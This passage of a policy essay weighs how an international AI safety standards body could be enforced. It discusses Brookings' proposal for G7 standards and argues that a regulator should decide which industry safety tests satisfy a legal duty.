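Enforcement is the other gap. Inspectors can visit a nuclear enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train models, a point SiliconANGLE (2026) made about a later international plan by Altman. A standards body that relied on voluntary access would learn only what its members chose to show it.

Brookings offers the most constructive reply. It would have the G7 accept the companies' offer on two conditions: governments and civil society must take part in writing the standards, and the result must be enforceable. It also wants the standards to cover market conduct, such as giving other firms access to computing power. That last idea would turn a safety negotiation into a fight over competition policy, and a first agreement could do without it. (Google and Meta both fund Brookings, which says donations do not influence its findings.)

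The two conditions are sound, but the precedents Brookings cites support a bigger role for governments than it proposes. Public officials wrote both the money-laundering standards and the Basel banking rules. The Basel Committee was also founded in 1974, not after the 2008 crisis as Brookings says. Its members had therefore worked together for decades before they agreed on Basel III, whereas an AI body would start without that experience.

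A minimum standard could still use industry's work while letting a regulator decide which tests count. The law would state the duty, such as testing for biological risk before release, and an industry standard would list tests that satisfy it. The regulator could remove a test once models could pass it without being safe, or add one that the companies had left out. The list would also have to be free to read, unlike most ISO standards, so that a ministry in Sierra Leone, for example, could find out what OpenAI has promised without buying a copy.
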